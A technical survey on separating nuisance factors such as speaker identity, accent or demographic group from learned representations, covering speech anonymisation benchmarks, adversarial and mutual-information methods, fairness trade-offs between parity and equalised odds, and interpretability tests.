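*Acoustic Teleportation via Disentangled Neural Audio Codec Representations* (Grundhuber, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) trains an audio encoder that represents the speech with one code of 64 numbers and the room with another. Swapping the room codes of two recordings makes each speaker sound as if they were in the other's room. In two-dimensional plots, the room codes cluster by room and the speech codes by speaker, with some leakage between them. The speech code deliberately keeps the speaker's voice, which most of the systems below try to remove.

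How thoroughly a system must remove the speaker's voice depends on its use. Programs that recognise words or emotions in the speech of new people can tolerate leftover traces of the voice, and voice conversion keeps the voice in a separate code. Anonymisation has to withstand deliberate attempts to identify the speaker. For example, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, mention call centres that want outside companies to analyse callers' emotions without learning who the callers are.

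An attacker on anonymised speech usually compares two recordings and decides whether the same person is speaking in both. A stricter attacker wrongly matches fewer strangers but misses more true matches. The equal error rate is the value of these two error rates when they are equal. It is 50% for an attacker who guesses and close to 0 for one who is nearly always right, so a higher rate means better protection. The word error rate is the usual measure of how well the words survive. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so added words can push it above 100%.

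### Known speakers and new ones

In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) considered a phone that encodes speech and sends only the codes to a server for transcription. They trained the encoder with gradient reversal against an adversary that classified the speaker as one of 251 people. Then they froze the encoder and measured the remaining speaker information in two ways. They trained the adversary further on the same 251 people, and trained a standard speaker verification system on the codes and tested it on 29 people whose speech was not used to train the encoder.

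| Input to the attacker | Known speakers named correctly | Equal error rate, new speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sound features | 93.1% | 5.7% | – |
| Codes, no adversary | 46.3% | 23.1% | 10.9% |
| Codes, weaker adversary | 6.4% | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Codes, stronger adversary | 2.5% | 19.6% | 12.5% |

Adversarial training almost succeeded by the first measure, but by the second it made new speakers slightly easier to recognise. The encoder had apparently learned to make 251 particular voices hard to tell apart without removing what distinguishes voices in general. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have had too few speakers or too little capacity, and note that it was not trained to compare recordings. Training the encoder to transcribe speech, with no adversary, had already raised the equal error rate from 5.7% to 23.1%.

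### A speaker adversary on quantised codes

Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Features*, entered a recent anonymisation system in the 2026 VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition with a common set of tests. The system works as follows:

1. A frozen network called wav2vec 2.0, which learned to transcribe English from 960 hours of speech, turns the recording into a sequence of codes.
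2. A trainable layer doubles the number of codes, and a quantiser replaces each one with an entry from a learned codebook.
3. A recurrent network and a waveform generator turn the chosen entries into sound.
4. The frozen network encodes the new sound, and the loss measures how far these codes are from the original ones. Nothing in the loss rewards natural speech, and the result sounds robotic.
5. During training only, a speaker predictor reads the codebook entries, and gradient reversal trains the quantiser to hinder it.

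The attacker anonymises 360 hours of speech with the same system, trains a new speaker verifier on the result as a probe, and then tries to match recordings of other speakers.

| Version | Attacker's equal error rate | Word error rate | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 3.9% | 1.8% | 71.1% |
| 65,536 entries, no adversary | 11.4% | 2.6% | 43.2% |
| 65,536 entries, speaker loss weighted 1 to 40 | 13.7% | 62.5% | 37.0% |
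| 2,048 entries, no adversary | 12.0% | 11.4% | 39.4% |
| 2,048 entries, speaker loss weighted 1 to 10 | 19.5% | 105.5% | 32.3% |

With the larger codebook, the adversary raised the attacker's error by about two points and the word error by sixty points. Three other adversarial versions had word error rates of about 100% or more, and the attacker's training failed on them, so they have no comparable privacy figure. The adversarial versions also trained for about twice as long, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The 2.6% may be too favourable, since the program that transcribes the test recordings is also built on wav2vec 2.0. After the challenge organisers fixed an error in their software, the equal error rate for the best version fell from 11.4% to 8.9%. Schneider and colleagues report no corrected figures for the adversarial versions.

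A codebook limits how much information the codes can hold, but not enough to guarantee anonymity. Each choice among 65,536 entries carries up to 16 bits, and the system makes about 100 choices a second, so the codes for one second of speech can carry about 1,600 bits, far more than the 33 needed to pick out one person from eight billion.

Schneider and colleagues think the speaker loss also kept the codes from capturing the words. One possible reason is that a reversed loss has no upper limit. The quantiser can always raise it by making the speaker predictor more confidently wrong, and scrambling the codes is one way to do that.

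### Aiming for equal probabilities

Choi, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SISER*, use a loss that does have a ceiling. Their system recognises emotions. A speaker classifier reads the code z and gives each training speaker k a probability P(k|z). The encoder and the emotion classifier then minimise

λ L_emotion − (1−λ) H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P(k|z) log P(k|z)

L_emotion is the ordinary loss for predicting emotion, and λ is 0.5. H(P) is the entropy of the speaker classifier's output. With eight training speakers, it reaches its maximum of 3 bits when each speaker has a probability of 1/8. The speaker classifier stays fixed during this step. In the other step, it learns from the true speaker labels while the rest of the model stays fixed.

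Gradient reversal rewards the encoder for making the speaker classifier confidently wrong, which can leave the speaker recoverable. The entropy loss does not reward confident mistakes, because their entropy is close to zero.

The two losses also differ once the probabilities are equal. The entropy is then at its maximum, so its gradient is zero. The reversed gradient on the classifier's score for the true speaker still has 7/8 of its maximum size, so it keeps changing the encoder even when the classifier is only guessing.

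Equal probabilities are the right target only if the speakers are about equally common. This is roughly true here, with 481 to 651 recordings per speaker.

Choi and colleagues used recordings of ten actors expressing four emotions. In each of ten runs, they trained on eight actors, validated on one and tested on the remaining one. Accuracy on the test speaker, averaged over the emotions, was 56.5% without an adversary, 57.0% with gradient reversal and 60.6% with the entropy loss.

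The results for the separate runs cast doubt on this gain. The runs with the entropy loss average 59.6%, although the paper prints their average as 62.7%, and the runs without an adversary average 59.2%. The entropy loss also comes out ahead in only four of the ten runs. These appear to be validation figures, so they don't directly contradict the test result, but they suggest a much smaller benefit. Choi and colleagues trained no probe on the finished codes and show only two-dimensional plots for two speakers, so it is unknown whether aiming for equal probabilities removed more of the voice.

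### When the voice is a shortcut

An adversary is more useful when speakers' voices happen to correlate with the labels in the training data. In *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) found such a correlation in ASVspoof 5, a dataset for training detectors of synthetic speech. When they sorted its recordings into 32 groups of similar voices, most groups contained only fakes, so a detector could do well on this dataset by recognising voices.

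The adversary predicts the code that a separate speaker recogniser gives to the recording, rather than a speaker label. The recogniser was trained on speech from 5,994 people, whereas the detector's training data contain 400. A compression term also limits how much information the adversary can use, so that it concentrates on the most prominent features of the voice and leaves the traces of synthesis intact. Dao and colleagues tested the detectors on nine other collections of recordings. Here the equal error rate measures mistakes in detecting fakes, so lower is better.

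| Detector | Equal error rate, nine collections pooled |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 13.7% |
| Adversary trained on speaker labels | 12.8% |
| Adversary trained on the recogniser's codes | 11.4% |
| Compression, no adversary | 11.8% |
| Adversary trained on the recogniser's codes, with compression | 10.2% |

Compression alone helped almost as much as the better adversary alone, and the combination did best, but the gains were uneven. On one collection, compression alone cut the error from 24.4% to 9.4%, while the combination cut it only to 23.2%. On ASVspoof 5's own test set, the combined system had an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 3.3% to 4.3% for four leading competitors. A higher error would be expected if the detector no longer uses a shortcut that works on that test set, but the competitors differ in other ways too. Dao and colleagues did not probe for remaining speaker information,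 so it is unclear how much the adversary removed.

In other tasks, the voice is legitimately related to the correct answer. In *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction*, Hafsati and Loughzali (2026) predict when a listener in a meeting will say "mm-hm" or "yeah", so that a robot can do the same at the right moments. They added a gradient reversal adversary trained to identify 146 listeners in the training set. On 24 unseen listeners, the area under the curve fell from 0.739 to 0.737, a drop smaller than the spread between training runs. Even when they made the adversary ten times stronger, a newly trained probe still identified the listener 80 times as often as chance. Stronger removal consistently lowered the area under the curve, although only within a range of 0.733 to 0.739.

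How often people make these responses varies about twice as much between individuals as how often they start speaking. This may explain the result, since removing the listener's identity could also remove information that helps predict the responses.

### Estimating shared information in speech synthesis

Two systems from 2020 penalise the information that style and content codes share. *Unsupervised Style and Content Separation by Minimizing Mutual Information for Speech Synthesis* (Hu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that reads a text aloud in the style of a reference recording. During training, the reference is also the recording that the system must reproduce, so the system can learn to pass the words through the style code, the same shortcut that Mathieu and colleagues described for images. A system that does this leaves out words when a user later supplies a different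 text.

Hu and colleagues first train the content encoder on text read by a single speaker, and then freeze it. They next train a style encoder and a new decoder to reproduce recordings of many speakers, while a MINE network estimates the mutual information between the content and style codes. The loss includes this estimate, with negative values set to zero because mutual information can't be negative. In one experiment, this cut-off improved recognition of the generated speech by about 30%.

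Hu and colleagues generated speech from texts paired with unrelated reference recordings, then transcribed it with a speech recognition program. The penalty lowered the word error rate from 35.7% to 20.3% on one collection and from 40.3% to 33.3% on another. They also froze the system and trained a new MINE network to estimate the mutual information between the two codes. The estimate stayed near zero for more than 50 passes through the data, but rose immediately for the system trained without the penalty. This is their closest equivalent to a probe, but it tests whether the two codes are related, not whether either reveals the speaker. The content code comes from text, so it cannot carry the reference speaker's voice. The researchers do not say whether the test included new speakers.

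In *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Speech Content and Style Representation*, Tjandra, Pang and colleagues (2020) take on a harder case, because the content and style codes both come from speech and training uses no text or speaker labels. The content encoder picks a codebook entry for each short stretch of sound, while the style encoder averages the whole recording into one vector. This design already favours the intended split, because the words in a recording change from moment to moment while the voice stays mostly the same. The training loss also penalises the remaining mutual information between the two codes, estimated with InfoNCE.

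Tjandra and colleagues tested the system on 40 unseen speakers by combining the content of one recording with the style of another. With 256 codebook entries, the penalty lowered the word error rate from 7.7% to 7.0% and raised the share of cases in which a speaker recogniser identified the intended voice from 50% to 60%. With 1,024 entries, the word error rate fell only from 6.3% to 6.1%, and recognition of the intended voice fell from 52% to 51%. The codebook and the averaging therefore seem to account for most of the separation between content and speaker identity. Tjandra and colleagues did not train a probe to identify the speaker from the content codes. They also computed the penalty from content codes averaged over time, so it could leave a speaker's speaking rhythm in the codes.

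### When only one speaker is expressive

Adversaries and penalties cannot easily separate factors that always occur together. Suppose a collection has ten equally common speakers, and Anna always sounds angry while the others never do. A code that records only whether the speaker is Anna then predicts the emotion label perfectly, and so does a code that records only whether the speaker is angry. Both carry 0.47 bits of information about the speaker label, so an adversary trained on speaker labels penalizes them equally. An adversary strong enough to remove Anna's identity must therefore remove the anger too.

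*SelfTTS* (Ueda, Lima and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that generates emotional speech in the voices of people who have recorded only neutral sentences. One encoder produces a speaker code and another produces an emotion code. Small networks are trained to predict each code from the other, while gradient reversal trains the encoders to make this prediction fail. Predictions are scored by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the predicted and actual codes point in the same direction. The codes can describe more than the labels do, such as how someone expresses anger, so this adversary can detect overlap that a label-based one would miss. The ambiguity remains, however, because if Anna and anger always occur together, a correct emotion code still predicts part of a correct speaker code.

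The second remedy supplies the missing combinations of speaker and emotion. Once the system can convert voices, it converts some training recordings to other speakers' voices and feeds them to the emotion encoder, which would then receive, for example, Anna's anger in Ben's voice. This deals with the coincidence more directly, but it works only as well as the voice conversion does.

Ueda and colleagues trained on ten speakers but withheld the emotional recordings of two, leaving eight expressive speakers, so the experiment doesn't test training with only one. In converted recordings, similarity to the intended emotion was 0.74 without an adversary, 0.75 with a label-based adversary and 0.85 with the cosine version. In synthesised speech, the label-based adversary reduced similarity to the target voice from 0.82 to 0.77, while the cosine version kept it at 0.81. Adding the converted recordings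 raised listeners' ratings of naturalness from 2.2 to 2.7 out of 5 but barely changed their ratings of emotion and voice.

The training data included neutral recordings from the two target speakers, so these results do not cover unseen speakers. The researchers reported a measure of similarity between the two sets of codes rather than training a new probe. It was 0.014 with the cosine adversary and 0.034 with the label-based one.

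In a test closer to the original problem, Ueda and colleagues added three neutral speakers from other collections, so that all the emotional recordings came from one set of recording conditions. When the system generated emotional speech in these speakers' voices, the word error rate was above 100% for all three. The researchers suspect that the difference in recording conditions was the cause. If so, the problem was that emotion coincided with recording conditions, rather than with speaker as before.

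### Protection depends on the attacker

The 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge compared 36 anonymisation systems, and Tomashenko and colleagues report that six reached an equal error rate of at least 40%, compared with 4.6% for the original speech. The highest rate, 49.5%, came from a system that transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read out the text. This system needs no adversarial training because the text doesn't record the speaker's voice. Its word error rate was only 3.8%, but a program recognised the emotion in just 30.6% of cases, compared with 71% for the original speech and 25% by guessing. The words themselves can still reveal who is speaking.

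Systems that separate codes kept more of the emotion. One reached an equal error rate of 40.4% and 60.8% emotion recognition, but its designers did not follow the rules for preparing the attacker's training data, which may have weakened the attacker. Another used gradient reversal to remove speaker identity from pitch and rhythm, and reached an equal error rate of 27%. The challenge report gives no result for that system without its adversary.

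A later competition invited teams to build better attackers. Four anonymisation systems had reached equal error rates of 40%, but the best attackers reduced these to around 20% on the same anonymised speech. (The report gives 20% or more in one place and below 20% in another.) If half the pairs of recordings come from the same speaker, an attacker's decision about a pair carries at least 1 − H₂(e) bits of information about whether the speakers match, where e is the equal error rate. That is 0.03 bits at 40% and 0.28 bits at 20%. Other work that Tomashenko and colleagues cite shows that the timing of sounds can identify a speaker after anonymisation.

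B5, one of the challenge's baseline systems, had an equal error rate of 34% under the 2024 rules. Schneider and colleagues list it at 21.3% under the 2026 rules, and 17.1% after the software correction. *LiveAnon* (2026) explains that the 2026 results are not comparable with those of 2024 because the 2026 attacker first trains on a large amount of converted speech.

A mathematical guarantee would not depend on the latest attacker. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) provides one for separated speech codes, and its highest equal error rate under the 2024 rules was 41.2%. However, a guarantee that covers only the speaker code cannot protect speaker information that has leaked into the content code.

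### Where the speech evidence points

Experiments on speech support the critics who doubt that adversarial training really removes unwanted information. In the experiments of Srivastava, Schneider, and Hafsati and Loughzali, a newly trained attacker could still identify the speaker. The largest privacy gains came from restricting what the codes could carry, through transcription or a codebook, rather than from an adversary.

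For new speakers, removing speaker identity most clearly improved the detection of fake speech, where the training data had made the voice a shortcut. Hafsati and Loughzali found no benefit in tasks where the correct answer depended partly on the voice.

Results on speech don't yet show whether direct penalties remove speaker identity better than adversaries do. The papers on systems that estimate mutual information don't report a speaker probe on content codes made from speech, and none of the anonymisation results compares the two approaches in the same network. A fair comparison would train the same encoder with each kind of loss in turn, tune both versions to the same word error rate, and retrain the strongest available attacker on the codes from each.

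## Does separation reduce bias?

When the nuisance factor is a person's sex, race or age, removing it is a question of fairness as well as accuracy. Leaving the group out of the data is not enough, because other features often reveal it. For example, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that accent and voice quality can reveal the group in a recording even if no label does. Designers therefore train encoders to hide the group from any model that uses their output. Whether this makes decisions fairer depends on which definition of fairness is used, and the common definitions conflict.

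### Parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. A bank that approves 45% of the men who apply for loans must also approve 45% of the women. Equalised odds requires equal error rates instead. Among applicants who would repay, the bank must approve the same share of each group, and likewise among those who would default. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that drops the condition on defaulters.

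If the code z is independent of the group s, any rule h that turns a code into a yes or a no satisfies parity.

1. The rule gives a yes exactly when z falls in some set A of codes, so P(yes | s) = P(z in A | s).
2. Since z is independent of s, P(z in A | s) = P(z in A), which is the same for every group.

The proof assumes nothing about h, so it also covers future classifiers, but it doesn't extend to equalised odds. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and the code is a single number that is 1 for 45% of each group. The bank approves everyone whose code is 1.

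| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved | 45 | 45 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Approved among those who would default | 0 of 40 (0%) | 15 of 70 (21%) |
| Wrong decisions | 15 | 15 |

The code contains no information about the group, yet a reliable applicant has a one in four chance of refusal in group A and no chance of refusal in group B.

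A better encoder could not fix this. Lin and colleagues explain that if the true rates differ between groups, no classifier that carries any information about the outcome can satisfy both definitions. For example, if the bank approved 80% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones in both groups, it would approve 52% of group A (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10%) but only 31% of group B (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10%).

An ordinary adversary therefore pushes towards parity, even if its designers intended a different definition of fairness. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017) argued that papers on adversarial training were often imprecise about which definition they were optimising. An adversary that also receives the true outcome pushes towards equalised odds, because the proof above then applies separately to good and bad borrowers. *Towards Equal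 Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) tested such an adversary on two datasets and found that it gave a substantially better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than standard adversaries did.

### What parity costs

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that parity forces a minimum number of errors. Let p_A and p_B be the true rates in the two groups, and ε_A and ε_B the shares of wrong decisions. Under parity,

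ε_A + ε_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

The proof is by counting, as in the earlier example of two hospitals with different shares of sick patients. If the bank approves a share r of both groups, it must be wrong about at least |0.6 − r| of group A and at least |r − 0.3| of group B. Whatever r is, these add up to at least 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. The bank in the table reaches this minimum.

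The bound doesn't determine how the errors are divided between the groups. Suppose group A makes up 90% of applicants. With r = 0.45, 15% of all decisions are wrong. With r = 0.6, the bank can be right about everyone in group A and wrong about 30% of group B, which makes its overall error 3%. Training that minimises the average error under parity will therefore tend to concentrate errors in the smaller group.

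Approximate parity is cheaper. If the approval rates may differ by 10 percentage points, the minimum falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

All these errors are measured against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased. For fairness, Lin and colleagues separately require that a label measure the same thing in every group. If 45% of both groups were in fact reliable, but the records showed 60% for group A and 30% for group B because past lenders had treated group B more harshly, then parity would cause no real errors. Equalised odds, calculated from the same records, would preserve the old bias. This is probably the best argument for parity, but it depends on evidence about the records rather than the encoder.

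Zhao and Gordon also ask when invariant codes lead to equal overall accuracy in the two groups. They show that the difference in error rates is at most the sum of three quantities: how unpredictable the outcome is within each group, how much the groups' codes differ, and how much the groups' best decision rules differ. Hiding the group removes only the difference between the codes.

### Early tests on census, credit and hospital records

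*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) appears to be the first paper to use an adversary for fairness. Its loss has three weighted terms, which train the model to reconstruct the input from the code, hide the group and predict the target. Edwards and Storkey tested the method on the Adult census records, with gender as the group, and on about 100,000 hospital records, with readmission as the target and white or non-white as the group.

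They compared the adversary with an earlier method that assigns people to clusters, each meant to reveal nothing about the group. They tried 100 random settings of each method on each of five splits of the data. The score was accuracy minus t times the parity gap, which is the difference in positive decisions between the groups, with t ranging from 0 to 3. The adversary scored higher at every t on both datasets, and its advantage was statistically significant for most values of t on the census data and for t up to about 2 on the hospital data.

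This was a fair comparison of two methods, but it did not test the general guarantee. Edwards and Storkey measured the gap only for the predictor they trained together with the encoder. A classifier that someone else later trained on the same codes might have found group information that this predictor ignored.

Xie and colleagues measured something closer to equalised odds in their credit and income experiments. For each value of the target, they called the less common group the "biased category", then averaged accuracy over these categories. They wanted to see whether the classifier recognises people who don't fit the pattern, such as members of a poorer group who have high savings. Adding an adversary raised this accuracy from 74.8% to 78.8% on the Adult data and from 64.8% to 67.6% on the German credit data. With the adversary, overall accuracy was 84.4% on Adult and 74.4% on German credit,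 higher than two earlier fair methods and similar to or lower than the classifier with no fairness constraint. A third dataset, on hospital stays, was uninformative because 85% of the people had the same label and every method was only slightly more accurate than always guessing that label.

The credit result comes from only 1,000 people, so a gain of 2.8 points could be due to chance. For the Adult result, as mentioned earlier, it is unclear whether the hidden attribute was age or gender. If it was gender, women would be the less common group among both high and low earners, and one of the two "biased categories" would be low-earning women, who fit the pattern. Xie and colleagues also don't report accuracy separately for the other group, so we can't tell whether the gap between groups narrowed.

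Zhao and Gordon's experiment allows this comparison. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict income on the Adult data and added an adversary that takes the last hidden layer as input. In this data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn above the income threshold. The error rates for men and women below are calculated from the sums and differences they report.

| Weight of the adversary | Parity gap | Errors, men | Errors, women | Errors, everyone |
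|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.9 points | 19.5% | 8.0% | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 19.6% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 20.1% | 9.5% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 23.6% | 12.4% | 20.1% |

An adversary with a moderate weight removed most of the parity gap while lowering overall accuracy by less than one point. Raising the weight tenfold barely narrowed the gap further and lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points. At that setting, the network's error rate on women was higher than the 11.3% that would result from labeling every woman a low earner. The difference between men's and women's error rates hardly changed at any setting.

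The theorem does not explain why the sum of the two error rates rose from 27.5% without an adversary to 36.0% with one. With a parity gap of 2.8 points, the theorem only requires a sum of at least 16.9%. The increase more likely happened because the adversary was strong enough to destroy useful information.

### Erasing race and gender from language-model codes

Akbari and colleagues measured fairness before and after applying Obliviator, their iterative kernel-based erasure method, to representations from already trained language models. The table gives the average parity gap across the possible predictions and the typical gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of each class that the classifier recognises.

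| Task and hidden attribute | Parity gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, mention task (race) | 21.9 → 0.6 points | 21.1 → 4.2 points |
| Biographies, BERT (gender) | 2.0 → 1.5 points | 15.7 → 4.6 points |
| Biographies, DeepSeek (gender) | 2.1 → 1.2 points | 15.2 → 6.6 points |

Erasure improved both measures in all three cases. The parity gaps for biographies look tiny only because they are averages over 28 professions. If the average weights every profession equally, the remaining 1.5-point gap is enough for someone to guess gender correctly from the predicted profession about 60% of the time, given equal numbers of men and women, so some dependence on gender would remain.

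The results were less favourable when race and sentiment were correlated. Akbari and colleagues built samples of tweets in which African-American English made up from 50% to 80% of the happy tweets and, correspondingly, from 50% down to 20% of the sad ones. They took representations of the tweets from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, and erased race from them without using the sentiment labels, until a probe could identify race only 55% of the time.

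| Share of African-American English among happy tweets | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment accuracy before | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Sentiment accuracy after | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |
| Parity gap before | 10.8 | 22.7 | 31.1 | 37.5 |
| Parity gap after | 2.4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| True-positive gap before | 13.6 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 38.2 |
| True-positive gap after | 9.1 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

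In the balanced sample, erasure lowered accuracy by less than one point. In the most skewed sample, it lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, leaving the classifier not far above guessing. Akbari and colleagues attribute the loss to the sample, which gives a distorted estimate of how race and sentiment are related in general. But part of the loss is unavoidable. In a sample with the 80% split, 80% of one group's tweets and 20% of the other's are happy. On test tweets with the same skew, Zhao and Gordon's bound would limit accuracy to about 73% at the observed parity gap. That limit does not explain most of the drop to 57.8%.

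This is a problem for using erasure to reduce bias, because a plain classifier is most biased on skewed data. The choice of language model also affects how much accuracy is lost. In a separate test on the biographies, codes from DeepSeek and LLaMA kept more profession accuracy than BERT's at the same level of gender erasure, so part of the loss comes from how a particular model mixes information about gender and profession.

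### When the harm is unequal error

If a speech recogniser mishears people with one accent more often than others, fairness requires a smaller difference in word errors. Parity does not apply here because the recogniser makes no decisions to equalise. Lin and colleagues reviewed more than 400 studies of fairness in speech technology and found that gradient reversal is widely used, including in speech recognition, emotion recognition and the detection of depression. They warn that training can be unstable and that the removal of unwanted information can be incomplete.

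In some studies, trying to remove a nuisance factor increased errors. Qin and colleagues (2022) tried plain gradient reversal to make speaker verification robust to ageing, and the error rate rose. Parekh (2026) used linear projection, without an adversary, to remove part of the accent information from an already trained speech recogniser. Word errors increased overall, and so did the gap between accents, because the recogniser needs some of the same information to identify words.

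Other systems do the opposite and train the network to recognise the accent. In one test on Spanish, this reduced word errors most for the accent that the system had transcribed least accurately. With a different network, it made transcription worse for every accent. Lin and colleagues conclude that designers must check in each case whether underserved groups benefit, and the same applies to removing accent information.

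### A guarantee for every later use

Removing group information from the codes is useful when many people will use them, even if it is not the most accurate way to fix any single classifier. Edwards and Storkey suggest that one party make the codes fair and another build the best predictor it can. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) calls such codes universal because, by the data processing inequality, parity then holds for all later predictions made from them. A hospital could share codes with outside research teams without having to inspect each team's classifier.

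Critics object that real codes still contain some information about the group. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that later users may recover the group if their models are more powerful than those used to hide it. But a small leak still limits the parity gap, because any decision can be used to guess the group. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a rule approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B. Guessing "A" for every approval and "B" for every refusal is then right 56% of the time. In general, if nobody can identify the group from the code with accuracy above a, no decision based on the code can have a parity gap above 2a − 1. Edwards and Storkey prove a version of this for a fixed family of classifiers.

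An accuracy limit of 55% would thus keep every parity gap below 10 points. The gaps after erasure in the skewed tweets, between 2.4 and 6.7 points, are consistent with that. A probe for race reached 63% accuracy on one of Elazar and Goldberg's adversarially trained encoders, and a limit of 63% would allow gaps of up to 26 points. But a must be the accuracy of the best possible attacker, and a probe gives only a lower limit on it.

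The guarantee also covers only decisions that use the code alone. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) points out that a feature can satisfy parity by itself and still make a set of features unfair, because two features can each be independent of the group but together reveal it. A lender who adds an applicant's postcode to a fair code has to test the combination as well.

### Group labels, and decisions that need them

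Training an adversary to hide the group requires a group label for every training example. Such labels are often expensive or private, and simple categories may miss people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Orgad and Belinkov tried to do without labels. Their method, BLIND, trains a second network to predict from the code whether the main classifier will be right. When the second network confidently predicts success, the classifier is probably using a shortcut, so the example gets less weight. A variant with labels gives less weight to examples whose race or gender is easy for a detector to predict. With a strength setting of 2, an example whose group the detector predicts with 90% confidence gets a weight of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, compared with 0.25 at 50% confidence.

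On tweets, with codes from BERT, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Race labels in training | Sentiment accuracy | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 77.9% | 26.7 points |
| BLIND | No | 76.1% | 24.0 points |
| Repeated linear erasure (INLP) | Yes | 75.6% | 19.6 points |
| Linear adversarial erasure (RLACE) | Yes | 73.5% | 14.2 points |
| Reweighting by predicted race | Yes | 76.2% | 12.4 points |

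Without race labels, the gap narrowed by less than three points, so the labels are hard to replace. Reweighting, which doesn't try to erase race from the codes, narrowed the gap more than either erasure method and kept more accuracy. With DeBERTa, another language model, both erasure methods narrowed the gap more than reweighting did, but INLP lost 14 points of accuracy. With BERT on biographies, BLIND left the true-positive gap unchanged.

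A fair decision can also require knowing a person's group. Jain and Wang (2021), whose work Lin and colleagues describe, left a speaker verification system unchanged but set a separate acceptance threshold for each gender and for children of different ages. At the same rate of false acceptances, the system then rejected fewer genuine users from the groups that a single threshold had penalised. A system cannot apply separate thresholds if the group cannot be recovered from the code or obtained from another source.

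An encoder that receives the group as an input, as Xie and colleagues' does, can correct for group differences before removing the group from the representation. If a test understates one group's ability by ten points, for example, the encoder could add ten points to that group's scores. But the system then needs each new person's group label, just as it would with separate thresholds, so this doesn't help designers who choose removal because they cannot collect that label. Removing the group can also cause problems when it is legitimately relevant to the prediction. Akbari and colleagues warn that removing age from medical data may reduce accuracy or lead a model to rely on spurious correlations with gender or race.

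### Measuring a particular case

An organisation deciding whether to remove group information from a representation should first identify the harm it wants to prevent. Parity suits cases where the recorded outcomes are suspect, such as arrests, which depend on where police patrol. Equalised odds suits cases where the outcomes are reliable and the harm is a wrong decision, such as a missed diagnosis. The organisation can check the recorded outcomes by having reviewers relabel a random sample from each group without seeing group membership. If the groups' rates differ less under the new labels, part of the original difference came from the labelling.

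The true rates determine the minimum loss of accuracy that parity requires, so it can be calculated before training a network. If the rates are 0.32 and 0.30, parity requires almost no loss of accuracy and the choice between definitions hardly matters, but the choice matters a great deal if they are 0.6 and 0.3.

The next step is to compare ordinary training, an adversary, an adversary that also receives the true outcome, reweighting, and separate thresholds for each group on the same data. Each method needs several strength settings, since Zhao and Gordon's adversary seems to lose little accuracy at a weight of 5 but a lot at 50. The results should list approvals, false positives and false negatives for each group separately, because a gap can close when one group's results get worse and no group's improve.

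Measuring bias against a small group requires a large test set. The Adult test set has 15,060 people but only about 560 high-earning women. If a classifier recognises half of them, its true positive rate for women has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a change of three points between two methods could easily be due to chance. With 3,200 qualified people in each group and true positive rates near 80%, the standard error of the difference between groups is one point.

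Strong probes are necessary only if other people will use the codes. If the codes serve a single classifier, and reweighting or separate thresholds work as well as the adversary, there is no reason to remove group information from the code.

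## Does separation make models easier to interpret?

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know why, and so may the bank's own staff. Supporters of separation expect it to help, because a code divided into content and style should be easier to read than one long list of numbers. "Easier to interpret" covers three claims, which need different tests:

1. A person can tell what each code, or each number in it, holds.
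2. Changing one code changes only the matching property of the output.
3. Someone can explain a prediction made from the content code without mentioning the nuisance factor.

### Changing one property at a time

In a model of handwritten digits, separation allows selective control if the decoder takes the digit only from the content code and the handwriting only from the style code, because a new style code then cannot change the digit. The usual evidence is a swap grid. Each image along the top supplies a content code, each image down the left side supplies a style code, and each cell shows the decoder's output for that pair. In a good grid, every column shows one digit and every row shows one handwriting. An interpolation moves gradually from the codes of one real image to those of another instead of swapping them.

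These pictures do expose some failures. In Mathieu and colleagues' interpolations between video-game characters, a raised hand fades in from the background instead of moving up. The training images contain only a fixed set of poses, and a code halfway between the codes for two poses doesn't produce the pose in between.

Grids of example swaps can also hide failures, because researchers choose which grids to print. Suppose 5% of swaps fail, independently of each other. A grid of 49 random swaps then has about an 8% chance of showing no failures, but someone who makes ten grids has a 57% chance of getting at least one without failures.

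Even a large random grid tests the codes only through the decoder, which can ignore leaked information. Jha, Anand and colleagues therefore train the encoder directly to keep content information out of the style code in *Disentangling Factors of Variation with Cycle-Consistent Variational Auto-Encoders* (2018). Their system, Cycle-VAE, decodes one random style code with the content codes of two different images, encodes the two resulting images, and penalises any difference between their style codes. This step does not remove style information from the content code, and Gabbay and Hoshen found that the system's two codes still shared information.

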